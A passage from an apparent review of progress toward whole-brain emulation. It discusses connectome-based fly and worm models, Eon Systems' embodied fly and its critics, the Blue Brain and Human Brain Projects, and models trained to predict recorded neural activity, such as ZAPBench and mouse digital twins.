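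Since different values might solve the task equally well, the researchers trained 50 networks and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Many visual neurons respond more strongly either to brightening or to dimming light, and experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving edges.

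The accuracy of the predictions depended on both the measured wiring and the training. Networks with the real wiring but random values still got the light and dark preferences right, but they predicted poorly which cells detect the direction of motion. Networks that included only the connections between cell types, not those between single neurons, made poor predictions even after training.

Even together, they did not always give a unique answer. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion, but across the 50 networks, the simulated cells preferred upward motion, downward motion or no direction. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the correct version's error was less than half a percent lower than its opposite's. A single fact from a living fly can identify the correct version. When the team kept only the networks in which T4c preferred upward motion,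 two of the cell types that feed into it also had the right preferences.

This method suits the motion pathway unusually well. The fly's eye repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times, which keeps the number of unknowns small, and biologists know what the circuit does, so they can choose a suitable task to train the model on. Nobody could specify such a task for most of a brain.

Researchers could train a model on recorded neural activity instead of on a task. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many neurons would need to be recorded. An artificial "teacher" network stood in for a brain, and a "student" network had the same wiring but did not start with the teacher's neuron properties. They trained the student to match the activity of a few teacher neurons. It then predicted the activity of the others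 well above chance, whereas a student without the teacher's wiring failed.

The number of recordings the student needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. For example, a network of 100,000 neurons whose activity is always a mixture of 20 patterns would need about as many recordings as a network of 10,000 neurons that also mixes 20 patterns. This is encouraging for modeling mammal brains, because researchers can record only a small share of their neurons.

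But an animal that does many things probably produces many more patterns than one that repeats a single task. The student also had a complete list of the connections, whereas a real connectome omits signals that bypass synapses, such as those Randi's team found in the worm.

### Simulated bodies

Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues describe a detailed simulated fly in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*. Several later projects have used it as a body for a brain model. The simulation runs in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and collisions. Each eye has 721 light sensors, and the antennae and mouthparts have odour sensors. The feet stick to surfaces, which sometimes let the fly climb slopes steeper than vertical. Without this adhesion, it slipped on slopes of 30 degrees.

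This simulated fly can walk without any model of a brain. Six linked oscillators, one for each leg, play back steps taken from films of real flies. Extra rules correct a leg that gets stuck on rough ground. The user steers the body with two numbers, which control its speed and turning.

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly body that walks and flies. They trained its controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to raise its score.

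### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual network and the NeuroMechFly body. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. The program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
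2. The brain model calculates its response to this input.
3. The program reads a few neurons that carry signals out of the brain. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed. Others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these signals into movements for 15 ms. The movements change what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

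The brain and body exchange information every 15 ms, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours. Eon compares the chosen output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and they work in groups. The visual network is connected to the brain model but has little influence on the simulated fly's behaviour, and Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative".

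Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, announced the fly in a post titled "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload", which Futurism quotes. Nemitz (2026) reports in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* that the company presented the fly as a real copy of a biological brain, not as an animation or a product of reinforcement learning.

Eon claims much less in its technical account, where it acknowledges that the neurons are highly simplified and that the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. The team chose the links between brain activity and movement by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and included only a handful of behaviours. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital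 sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that this is not a full copy of a fly, and said he would rather call it a "digital twin" or an embodied model.

The brain model comes fairly close to Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation, although its neurons differ only in wiring and transmitter, not in how they respond. But Shiu's team had published that model in 2024, and it already reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. Only the connection to a body was new. The brain model influences when the simulated fly turns, grooms or eats, but the controllers work out how to move its legs, so the lifelike steps in the video are evidence about the controllers rather than the brain model. Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported on the announcement.

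Accounts differ on how Eon made that connection. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts and trained the networks to walk like a fly. Eon Systems says that it slightly modified existing walking controllers, trained by imitation learning, and set the links between brain and controllers by hand. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, because the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* counts imitation learning as a kind of reinforcement learning.

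The remaining disagreement matters because training the links between brain and body might have produced sensible behaviour from almost any brain model. If the team instead set the links by hand, the behaviour partly reflects what biologists already knew about those output neurons. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual network, told The Transmitter that a random network attached to NeuroMechFly in the same way might also produce a walking fly.

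### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a simulated fly body to a simulated worm brain. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through randomly chosen links. The group kept the worm's own wiring among its 302 neurons and did not train them. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked with joint movements close to those of real flies.

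Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs. The trained network had learned to produce walking from whatever activity it received. A fly connectome in the same position might also contribute very little, and nobody could tell by watching the simulated fly walk.

Modellers can check for this by replacing the connectome with random wiring and repeating the training. If the fly walks just as well, the real wiring was not responsible. Brunton's group expected a random network to work equally well in their sphinx but did not test this, and one of the paper's reviewers asked them to. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl using rhythmic activity, which is also useful for walking, so the worm's brain may have contributed something.

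Many of the game demonstrations of September 2026 had a similar problem. After the release of the male fly connectome, developers connected models of it to video games. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulated sensory neurons, the resulting activity worked the controls, and damage to the player activated two dopamine neurons. Another developer's model played Super Mario 64, but Mario repeatedly bumped into walls, according to Gizmodo. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could account for most of the performance. The developer of a model that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it had overlearned one track and could not play others.

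### Real wiring against random wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues carried out the comparison using Vaxenburg's fly body in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). They built a controller around the FlyWire connectome and kept its wiring fixed. They trained its inputs, its outputs and a set of values for each neuron, first to imitate an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They trained three other networks the same way: a connectome rewired so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, a completely random network, and an ordinary artificial network with more adjustable values. The table gives each network's average error in direction, in degrees, at a walking speed of 3 cm a second.

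| Network | Straight ahead | Turning at 4 radians a second | Turning at 7 radians a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best, so it contributed something. But the rewired fly could still walk, with errors only about 40 to 60 percent larger. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, although other fly modellers treat it as inhibitory, so many connections in their best network probably had the wrong sign. Training can evidently compensate for such mistakes, so the fact that a trained model walks well is weak evidence that its brain works like a fly's.

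In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training nothing. They built a model of 172,433 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept Shiu's values unchanged, and connected it to NeuroMechFly through fixed rules. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. They reached 95 percent of the sources on average with the real wiring and 18 percent with rewired connections. Flies that wandered at random reached about 7 percent.

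The gap is large, but the brain model had a fairly small part in the navigation. It mainly determined that the smell was attractive, while a hand-written rule did the steering. The rule calculated each turn from the difference in odour between the fly's left and right, then multiplied it by one number from the brain model, which measured whether the mushroom body favoured approach or avoidance. In a smaller arena with three odour sources, flies without a mushroom body found none of them. When the researchers fixed the number at 1.44, close to its normal value, the same flies found all three.

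Tests without the simulated body reveal more about the wiring. Minnick and colleagues chose 15 pathways with known roles and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed in full, including those that suppress feeding in response to bitter tastes and those that trigger an escape from approaching objects. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input synapses.

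Several failures had identifiable causes. The neuron that triggers an escape jump could not drive the jump's motor neuron, because in real flies gap junctions carry much of that signal. It did so once the researchers added the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side. DNa01, one of the neurons Eon uses for steering, turned the fly the wrong way when the fly's smell neurons were silent and the right way when they were active. DNa01 steers by reducing activity on one side, so there must already be activity on that side.

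The model also responded more weakly to sugar than Shiu's. Shiu and colleagues had chosen the 0.275 mV value so that sugar would activate MN9. With the same value in another fly's map, MN9 did not fire when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, and it fired only about twice a second when they fired 200 times. The constant may therefore need adjusting from one map to the next.

The simulated smell circuit behaved least like the real one. Any odour activated about 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The researchers could bring the activity close to the normal range by reducing one class of synapses to 15 percent of their original strength.

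This error would have been easy to miss in an experiment on learning. Minnick and colleagues let a simulated dopamine signal weaken the synapses through which Kenyon cells promote approach. After they paired the signal with an odour, none of 20 flies reached the source, as expected if they had learned to avoid it. But flies that received the signal without the odour also avoided the odour, because their Kenyon cells fired constantly. With the weakened synapses in the smell circuit, only the flies that had experienced the odour and the signal together stayed away.

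## What the worm projects, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project achieved

Fly modellers had a running brain model almost as soon as they had a complete connectome, but worm modellers have had a wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no emulation. Schons reports that critics ask how anyone can hope to emulate something bigger than a worm. They also point to the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to model a rodent's brain and closed in 2024 without completing one.

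### Early worm models and OpenWorm

Zanichelli and colleagues trace efforts to simulate the worm back to a 1991 model of how it crawls. Researchers planned more complete models in the late 1990s but never built them. In 2005 a team led by Suzuki simulated the worm's motor control. They had no measured values for its neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke like a real one, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. Many other sets of values would probably have worked too, so the result is little evidence of what the real values are.

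On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. This led to OpenWorm, an open project that started in 2011 and relies largely on volunteers. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. One program, c302, models the neurons, and another, Sibernetic, models the soft body and the fluid around it as about 100,000 particles that push on one another.

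According to the project's own roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026), the model has 302 identical neurons as of February 2026, with ion channels based on measurements of worm muscle. The neurons drive 95 muscles, which bend the body, but the body sends no signals back, so the simulated worm cannot sense touch or its own posture.

A standard OpenWorm run simulates 15 milliseconds. OpenWorm reports that speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of a real worm's. But a crawling worm takes at least a second to complete one wave of its body, so 15 ms covers at most 1.5 percent of a wave, far too little to test its frequency. The automated tool for comparing the simulation with real worms was also broken. Longer runs are possible, and OpenWorm has published a film of five simulated seconds.

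OpenWorm proposes to replace the identical neurons in its model with neurons of 128 classes, using gene activity to set each class's channels. It would calibrate the method on about 20 neurons whose conductances researchers have measured. It would then add touch and neuropeptides, and eventually all 959 cells of the adult body.

Before any of that, the project needs five pieces of infrastructure, including working test software. It estimates these would take 133 hours in total, less than a month's work for one person. In February 2026, none of the five had a named leader. OpenWorm pays some junior contributors small stipends, partly from donations.

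Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, was based on the view that there was too little data to model the worm. Its founder, David Dalrymple, wanted to use light to activate the worm's neurons and record their responses, then build a model from them. He wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still unsolved in 2020.

The tools were not ready. Researchers struggled to follow single neurons as the worm bent and stretched, and NeuroPAL, a worm strain in which every neuron is colour-coded for identification, was not published until 2021. Zanichelli and colleagues say such difficulties helped inspire focused research organisations, which are set up to carry out one large project that needs many kinds of engineering.

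### BAAIWorm

In December 2024, Zhao, Ma and colleagues in Beijing published BAAIWorm, a simulation with the closed feedback loop that OpenWorm lacked. Food in the virtual environment stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the network's activity contracts the muscles. The resulting movement changes how much food the worm senses. The simulated worm moves towards the food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

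The simulated body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, one more than a real worm has. The program calculates thrust and drag only at the body's surface instead of simulating all the surrounding fluid, so it can run the body and its surroundings in real time at 30 frames a second.

The neurons are much more detailed than OpenWorm's. Each is a multi-compartment model with segments less than 2 micrometres long, and the team used 14 types of ion channel. They checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings. For each of the others, they used the parameter values of whichever of the five had the most similar function.

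Next they adjusted the synapses and gap junctions until the correlations in activity between pairs of simulated neurons roughly matched those between the same pairs in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was typically off by about 0.28. They did not require each synapse to have the sign its neurotransmitter would suggest, so some connections may be excitatory in the model but inhibitory in the worm.

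Like any model fitted to correlations, BAAIWorm could reproduce the recordings even if it gets the causes of the activity wrong. A harder test would be to activate its neurons one at a time and compare the responses with those in the atlas by Randi's team.

The team found that removing the model's synapses, gap junctions or neuronal branches disrupted its activity and impaired its forward movement. The model therefore depends on its wiring, but this does not establish that a real worm uses its wiring in the same way. The model's realistic movement does not establish this either, as Brunton's digital sphinx showed.

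Published neuron counts for BAAIWorm differ. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron system, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons and list expansion to the full network as future work. If the count is 136, the model has 45 percent of the worm's neurons, half the share they require of a whole-brain model. It also produces only one main behaviour and has simplified senses.

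### Why there is still no emulated worm

Explanations of why the worm is hard to emulate usually start with its unusual neurons. Most do not spike, so modellers cannot simply use integrate-and-fire neurons, and their voltage changes are often too small for present indicators to show clearly. But smooth signals also change more slowly than spikes, which makes them easier to record and control. The worm's unusual neurons are a better reason to doubt that lessons from it will apply to mammals than to think it is impossible to emulate.

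The shortage of electrical measurements explains more. BAAIWorm's team had measurements from only five of the worm's 302 neurons to check its model against, and OpenWorm hopes to use about 20. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Baker and colleagues credit OpenWorm with "a massive step in the right direction" but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along", arguing that nobody could have worked out the missing values from behaviour or ordinary neural activity.

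Experiments by Randi's team showed that measuring more synapses would not have been enough, because worm neurons also influence one another through neuropeptides. No worm simulation included neuropeptides at the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' review, and a bigger budget for OpenWorm in 2011 would not have changed this.

Progress still depended on money and organisation. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* points out that the existing datasets on genes, wiring and activity come from different worms and are too small for a whole-worm model. In 2021 Stephen Larson, OpenWorm's longtime leader, called for an institute to bring the necessary specialists together. In 2025 there was still no focused research organisation for the worm.

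Modellers have had the worm's wiring since 1986, but they have had most of the other data they need for less than ten years, so their failure to emulate the worm is not as bad as it looks. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and only in the 2020s could they stimulate neurons across the worm's head one by one while recording the others.

### A plan to measure the whole worm

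Haspel and colleagues propose to treat the worm like a microchip whose designers have lost the plans. Engineers can simulate a chip if they know how each transistor's output depends on its inputs. The researchers would measure the same relation for every neuron and muscle cell, including influences that bypass synapses. They would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash activates a different random handful of neurons in each worm.
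2. Use narrow channels to line up ten paralysed worms under a microscope, flash the light and record calcium throughout their bodies about ten times a second.
3. Identify each neuron by its NeuroPAL colours.
4. Train a neural network on the pooled data to predict each cell's activity from that of the others, and connect it to a simulated body.
5. Expand some of the worms afterwards to map their wiring and molecules.

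Of worms with 302 neurons, about 13 percent would have no light-sensitive neurons and could serve as controls. About 72 percent would have one to three, fewer than the 80 percent that Haspel and colleagues give.

They estimate that they need 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. This is 250 hours, although their paper gives it as "250 days". A microscope that recorded ten worms at once could collect it in 25 hours, excluding loading time. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, but artificial stimulation improved them much more.

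The estimate may be too low if neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways. Among 900 worms, any one neuron would be light-sensitive in about

900 / 150 = 6

worms, and a given pair of neurons in only

900 / 150² = 0.04

so most pairs would never occur together. Haspel and colleagues say that one setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, which would raise the figure for a pair to about two worms. Most combinations of three neurons would still be missing, and the network would have to infer their effects.

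The plan also assumes that data from different worms can be pooled. Every worm has the same neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Haspel and colleagues would include this variation by building perhaps 1,000 slightly different virtual worms, which should vary in behaviour as much as real ones. The virtual worms would have to crawl, feed, defecate and lay eggs. The plan leaves out learning because it takes longer than the recordings.

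Haspel has estimated the work could take up to ten years and involve about 20 laboratories. Since the recording is short, most of that time would presumably go into automating the experiments, identifying the neurons and building the model.

Progress since then has been piecemeal. Some groups have trained networks to predict the worm's activity from past recordings. Researchers at the University of Washington built modWorm, a model that combines the complete connectome with muscles, a body and posture feedback. The simulated worm can crawl forwards and backwards.

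### The Blue Brain Project

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, with funding mainly from the Swiss government. The project aimed to reconstruct the mouse brain in biological detail, but its main early results came from rats. Unlike the worm projects, which had a wiring diagram but few electrical measurements, Blue Brain had many recordings from single cortical cells but no connectome.

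The Blue Brain Project's best-known result is *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), by Markram and 81 co-authors. They modelled 0.29 mm³ of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, using about 31,000 multi-compartment neurons and 37 million synapses. They distinguished 207 types of neuron by shape and electrical behaviour. Nolte and colleagues later used this model in their study of noise and chaos.

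The team inferred the wiring with rules. They filled the virtual tissue with copies of neurons whose shapes they had traced under a microscope, and a program then found every place where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. This gave far too many contacts, so the program deleted some until the density of synapses along axons and the number per connected pair of neurons matched laboratory measurements.

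They needed rules because experimenters had studied only a few dozen of the possible kinds of connection in any detail. The neurons fell into 55 types by shape, which allows 55 × 55 = 3,025 kinds of connection from one type to another.

Such rules can give the right average wiring without giving the wiring of any real animal. Suppose that 100 cells of one type and 100 of another form 10,000 possible pairs, and 10 percent of the pairs are connected. A program that picks 1,000 pairs at random gets the total right, but only about 100 of its connections will match real ones. Blue Brain's program did better than chance because it took the cells' shapes and positions into account. But in the same year Narayanan Kasthuri, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues traced a tiny block of mouse cortex with an electron microscope and found that closeness alone does not predict which axons and dendrites form synapses.

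The Blue Brain Project's simulated tissue behaved like cortex in several respects. Its activity switched abruptly between synchronised and irregular firing as the team changed the calcium level. Some cells fired in step with their neighbours and others did not, as in living animals. The team had fitted the single neurons to recordings but did not tune the whole network to produce these results, so they count as predictions.

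The model had no gap junctions, glia or lasting plasticity, and no body or behaviour. Critics complained that the model's detail had revealed little about what the cortex does. Defenders replied that the model was a first draft, which brought scattered measurements together and exposed the gaps between them. Blue Brain later built a larger model of 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of a rat's brain. The project also released a cell atlas of the mouse brain and much of its software, which other laboratories can still use.

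Neither model was an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard, because each used statistical wiring and covered only a small part of a brain. Blue Brain tested whether rules could replace a measured connectome, so its shortcomings are weak evidence about what modellers could do with one.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 Markram told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a detailed, working artificial human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he had conceived, as one of its flagship research programmes. It was to last a decade and receive roughly €1 billion.

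Conflict over the Human Brain Project came quickly. In 2014 its leaders dropped a division on cognitive neuroscience from the core plans for the next stage. That July, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred more signed later. They objected to the project's management and narrow approach, called for an independent review, and threatened to boycott the project. Many considered it far too early to simulate a human brain from the bottom up.

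The project's leaders replied that it was mainly a computing programme, meant to build tools for all neuroscientists, and that laboratory research had other funding. The funding proposal partly supports them, since most of it concerned shared computing platforms, but Markram had won public attention by promising a simulated brain.

In March 2015, a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre, largely agreed with the critics. It found that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations about simulating the whole brain, which damaged the project's scientific credibility. It recommended changing the management, bringing back cognitive neuroscience and concentrating on tools. The project dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram and made building research infrastructure its main aim.

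When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, it had cost about €600 million, of which the EU had paid about €400 million. It had not simulated a human brain in the sense Markram had promised. It left behind EBRAINS, an online collection of data, brain atlases and simulation software, and it supported the development of two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg.

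One of the Human Brain Project's most practical results used far less detail than Blue Brain. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille builds models of individual epilepsy patients' brains from scans, treating each region as a single unit, and uses them to estimate where seizures begin. French hospitals have tested whether this helps surgeons decide what to remove. These models belong near level 2 or 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which is much coarser than single neurons. They may be useful in medicine, but they do little to advance whole brain emulation.

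Defenders of the Human Brain Project can fairly argue that it should be judged by the aims it adopted in 2015, and that its atlases and shared software are worth having. Critics can reply that the EU could have funded these without promising a simulated brain, and that the project was too fragmented to take full advantage of its size.

### Which failures count against emulation

Better management might have prevented the Human Brain Project's public quarrel, but it could not have produced a simulated human brain by 2023. Even in 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of human cortex was a cubic millimetre. The 2009 promise depended on rules that could replace nearly all the missing measurements, and no one had shown that such rules existed. Its failure is evidence against relying on such rules, and against announcing a date before anyone has the data.

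The worm projects give stronger evidence that emulation is hard, because they had the wiring diagram. The most discouraging result is that synapse counts predicted the worm's neural activity poorly in Randi's experiments, which rules out the simplest plan of scanning a worm and simulating its wiring alone. A model that includes the other signals between neurons could still work, since Randi's team could measure their effects.

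Haspel's plan would be a much better test than any project so far. If modellers had every neuron's measured responses and their virtual worms still reacted wrongly to new stimulation, the likely causes would be slow chemical states, complicated combinations of inputs, or differences between individuals. Any of these would be a bigger problem in larger brains, where researchers cannot measure nearly as much. Success would show that a small nervous system can be emulated from measurements of its cells, but not that researchers could infer those measurements from a scan.

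## Models trained on brain recordings, and tests of a model's fidelity

A network can learn to predict a brain's activity from recordings, without a wiring diagram. Developers give it stretches of recorded activity, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its internal values to reduce the error. Language models learn similarly, by predicting the next word. The network's parts don't have to correspond to neurons or synapses, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it is a simulation unless someone can show that its internal workings match the brain's.

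### Predicting activity in worms and zebrafish

In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (2024), Quilee Simeon and colleagues used calcium recordings from 284 worms to train several kinds of network to predict activity one time step ahead. Each doubling of the data lowered the error by roughly the same amount. The networks did not make good long-range predictions. To predict further ahead, such a network has to use its own predictions as input in place of recordings, so early errors carry into later predictions.

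Zebrafish modellers have a public test. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, released a two-hour calcium recording of 71,721 neurons in one young fish, which they held still while visual patterns changed around it. A model receives either the last 4 images of the brain (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes). It must then predict every neuron's activity in the next 32 images, or about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error,

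MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted − recorded|

where the sum runs over all N neurons and the result is averaged over many starting points. The recording covers nine visual conditions. Modellers train on 70 percent of the data from eight of them and may not train on the ninth at all.

One simple baseline predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and another predicts its average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus. Trained models mostly beat both. But with just 4 seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline when predicting half a minute ahead. Among models that worked from each neuron's activity trace, those that could also use other neurons' activity did no better overall than those that treated every neuron separately. Neurons in a brain influence one another, so these models were probably missing much of what an emulation would need.

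In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) did better by predicting the three-dimensional video of the brain directly. With short context, their model had an average error of about 0.027 on a scale from −0.25 to 1.5. This small error overstates the model's accuracy. For example, if a neuron is silent 95 percent of the time and has an activity of 0.5 the rest of the time, a model that always predicts silence has an average error of only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, even though it predicts none of the neuron's activity.

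The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is a more revealing measure. Over the half minute, it averaged 0.15 with short context and 0.19 with long context, where 1 would be perfect. The best model based on separate traces scored 0.12 and 0.16, respectively.

Immer and colleagues also tried training first on recordings from up to eight other fish, which did not help. About 14 percent more data from the same fish lowered the error by 1.5 percent. They suspect that recordings from different fish differ too much, for example in noise levels.

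Later entries improved on the video model with far less computation. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) had a language model write forecasting programs and repeatedly revise the promising ones. With short context, one program beat all the original entries except at predicting the very next image, where a second program did best. Each program trained in under two hours on one graphics processor, whereas the video model had needed 36 hours on 16 more powerful ones.

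Aygün and colleagues also had the system build a model from Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. It performed about as well as the trace-based models but did not beat the video model. Its neurons had no synapses, and a separate network corrected their activity to account for the neurons' effects on one another.

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an even smaller error, below 0.02 for the next step. But that model predicts the probability of a spike instead of the brightness of the calcium indicator, so its score is not comparable with ZAPBench scores.

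### Digital twins of mouse cortex and the human brain

Models of the mouse visual cortex have performed better. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types and anatomy* (2025), Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded about 900 minutes of activity from eight mice watching film clips and trained a shared network on all eight. For a new mouse, they kept the shared part and fitted only the part that links it to that mouse's neurons, which required much less recording than training a new network from scratch.

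Stanford Medicine calls the result a "digital twin" and reports that it predicted the responses of tens of thousands of neurons to new videos and images. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots and noise patterns. The team used the MICrONS data to show that the values the model had learned for each neuron could help predict the neuron's type and some of its connections.

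The mouse model's task is easier than ZAPBench's in one respect, because the model receives the film as input, and the film drives much of the activity in the visual cortex. The model predicts how this one part of the brain responds to what the mouse sees, but not how the mouse will then behave.

In November 2026 Stanford announced a similar project for the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not say how much they are giving. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what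 they experienced.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Its main weakness as a route to emulation is the imaging. Functional MRI measures blood flow and oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. Shapson-Coe's cubic millimetre of human cortex held about 16,000 neurons, so an MRI measurement of that volume would combine the effects of them all. The project's other method, magnetoencephalography, detects the brain's magnetic fields. It can follow changes within milliseconds but locates them poorly. The volunteers undergo the two kinds of scan one after the other, so the model will have to combine records of different moments.

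Zanichelli and colleagues consider non-invasive imaging too coarse for emulation. A model trained on it might still predict which regions respond to a film, or how a disorder changes those responses. The Stanford team's stated goals are research and better care for patients. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses "digital twin" to mean a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt, which is much more ambitious. Neither Stanford's mouse model nor its planned human one would be a twin in that sense.

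### Whether prediction could replace a scan

Training a model on recordings requires no scan, so the subject can stay alive and supply more data later. Researchers also don't have to decide which biological details matter, because a network can in principle learn any effect that a neuropeptide or an astrocyte has on the recorded activity without anyone having identified the cause.

The main objection is that recordings, like the diary in Zanichelli and colleagues' example, may contain too little information to determine how a brain works. A million-word diary with about 10 bits of information per word would contain about 10 million bits, or one for every 16 million synapses in the writer's neocortex, so very different brains could have produced it.

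Brain recordings contain far more information than a diary, but they too are limited to what happened while someone was recording. If a fish meets no predator during two hours of recording, a model trained on that recording has little basis for predicting how the fish would escape from one. Similarly, most of a person's memories would never come up in 140 hours of imaging.

A trained model can also make correct predictions through the wrong mechanism. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this on a simulated zebrafish because they could compare the results with its true circuit, which has 36 units and helps the fish swim along with moving patterns. They used a language model to search for programs that predicted the circuit's activity under three patterns of motion, and kept a fourth for testing.

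The best program's error on the familiar patterns was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions on the new pattern were poor. It had made little use of the real connections between two groups of neurons and relied on feedback within one group, although the true circuit has no such feedback.

The team then repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including which connections existed but not their strengths. The best program now handled the new pattern. It also correctly identified which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, and roughly how strong they were. Its error in estimating the neurons' effects on one another was less than a thirtieth of the first program's.

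This suggests that the two approaches work best together, with a scan supplying the wiring and recordings supplying the missing values. Lappalainen's fly model and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations also support this. But the simulated circuit was tiny, and the researchers could observe all of it without noise. They also knew every connection, which researchers working with a real connectome do not.

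### Testing a model's fidelity

Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that the field had no standard way to evaluate emulations. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, as well as predictions of activity. Viren Jain, who worked on ZAPBench, says in Google's *How we built one of the most ambitious datasets in brain activity* that researchers have rarely tested even how well brain models predict activity.

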